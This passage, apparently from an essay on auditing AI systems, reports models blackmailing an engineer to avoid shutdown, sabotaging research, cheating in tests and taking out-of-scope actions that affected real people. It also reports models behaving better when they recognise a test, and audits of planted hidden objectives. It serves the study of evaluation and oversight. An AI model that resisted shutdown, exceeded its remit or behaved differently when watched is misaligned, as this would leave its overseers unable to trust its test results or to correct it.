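Training can also teach a model to pass a particular test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied honeypots, fictional situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the misbehaviour rate on the honeypots only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more examples to about 1 per cent.

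But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Suppose that 95 per cent of well-behaved models and 20 per cent of badly behaved ones would pass a blackmail test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, meaning that well-behaved models are 4.75 times as likely to pass. If developers train all the models on similar scenarios, the pass rates might become 99 and 95 per cent. The ratio would fall to 1.04, and a pass would provide almost no information about how a model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

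Training did carry over when the examples showed the assistant advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. These examples reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better on an older version of the automated audit.

These results show that auditors need tests unlike the training data. They do not show that auditors need internal access, because the audits that exposed the problem were also behavioural. Tests unlike the training data lose value over time if developers use the scores to choose between training methods, because the methods they keep are the ones that happen to do well on those tests.

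A simple change to a honeypot can suggest what a model's good conduct depends on. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. The name should make no difference to a model that simply avoids sabotage. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model had partly detached from the character shaped by its safety training. This test needs only black-box access and is the same kind of discriminating test that exposed shortcuts in image classifiers.

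### When a model recognises a test

Most robustness tests change something about the task, such as the camera, the hospital or the wording of a question. None of these changes need affect whether the model recognises that it is in a test. Let x be the task, and let t be what the model takes its situation to be. If the model always recognises the test, then however many tasks an auditor tries, the results estimate only

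P(good conduct | x, t = test)

while the public depends on

P(good conduct | x, t = real use)

An auditor cannot learn the effect of t by varying x, just as one could learn nothing about classifier B from photographs taken on a new continent when the cows in them still stood on grass.

An auditor also cannot simply set t to "real use". A model has only its input for distinguishing a test from real use, so it could not do so if the inputs were identical. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, which is right for identical inputs. But an AI agent's later inputs include the results of its earlier actions, which a safe test has to simulate.

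Behavioural tests with live internet access can be harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left internet access on while testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test. Repeating the test would not settle the question, because both explanations predict good scores.

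Models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem.

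In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes how often a model recognises tests from how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic used internal readouts to address part of this question. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The readouts provided evidence that behaviour alone might not. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test, so readers can't tell whether recognition made its behaviour look better or worse.

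Experiments that change the available cues can measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the experiment, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

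Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

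The two experiments are compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's conduct mentioned behaviour, so it also hinted at the objective. What matters may therefore be the model's estimate of what the test rewards, which is close to what Højmark and colleagues manipulated. If so, test scores can be misleadingly bad as well as misleadingly good.

Auditors can make tests more realistic without risking real harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as simulated research assistants inside an AI company and examined whether models could distinguish such tests from deployment. AISI researchers summarised tasks from their own use of a coding agent and ran them through the simulation. If a model recognises a test built around a real task, it has probably noticed something unrealistic in the simulation, which the testers can then improve.

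A researcher with internal access can also change t by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations, for instance to weaken the network's representation of being in a test, and then running the same scenario again. Nanda's talk cites work by Anthropic on test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. If the model behaves worse after the edit, its earlier score probably depended on recognising the test. But the edit could also disturb something else, or open a dormant path like the one in the three-unit network, so it would be useful to check that behaviour on ordinary tasks stays the same. An auditor limited to queries cannot do this experiment, but Nanda suggests a behavioural substitute, in which the model's chain of thought is edited so that it seems to have concluded that the situation is real.

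### Audits of a planted objective

Researchers can in principle compare kinds of access by hiding something in a model and letting auditors look for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind by Marks and colleagues (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then audited the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of its training data.

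Several teams identified both the hidden objective and the particular biases. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The result is therefore poor evidence for the value of white-box access, because training data are neither the model's behaviour nor its internal states. To measure that value, an experimenter would have to give every team the same data but only some teams the weights.

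Training data may also be unusually helpful when someone has planted the objective, since the training examples were written to teach it. Reward-seeking in o3 seems to have grown out of reinforcement learning, and the training data may contain no document that describes it. An auditor searching the data for suspicious text could easily miss such a motive.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the model does not admit to when asked. Their automated investigator found behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations. Better adversarial training to keep the behaviour hidden made the audits harder still. An auditor's success rate therefore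 partly measures how well the behaviour was hidden.

A reader commenting on Nanda's post suggests that audit experiments may favour behavioural methods. Developers put far more effort into making a released model sound friendly than researchers put into training a model for an experiment. A released model's outputs may therefore reveal less about its motives, while its internal states remain comparatively informative. Nanda agreed in principle, but hopes that some behavioural methods will work despite this pressure. The suggestion is hard to test on released models because nobody planted their motives, so there are no known answers to check the auditors' conclusions against.
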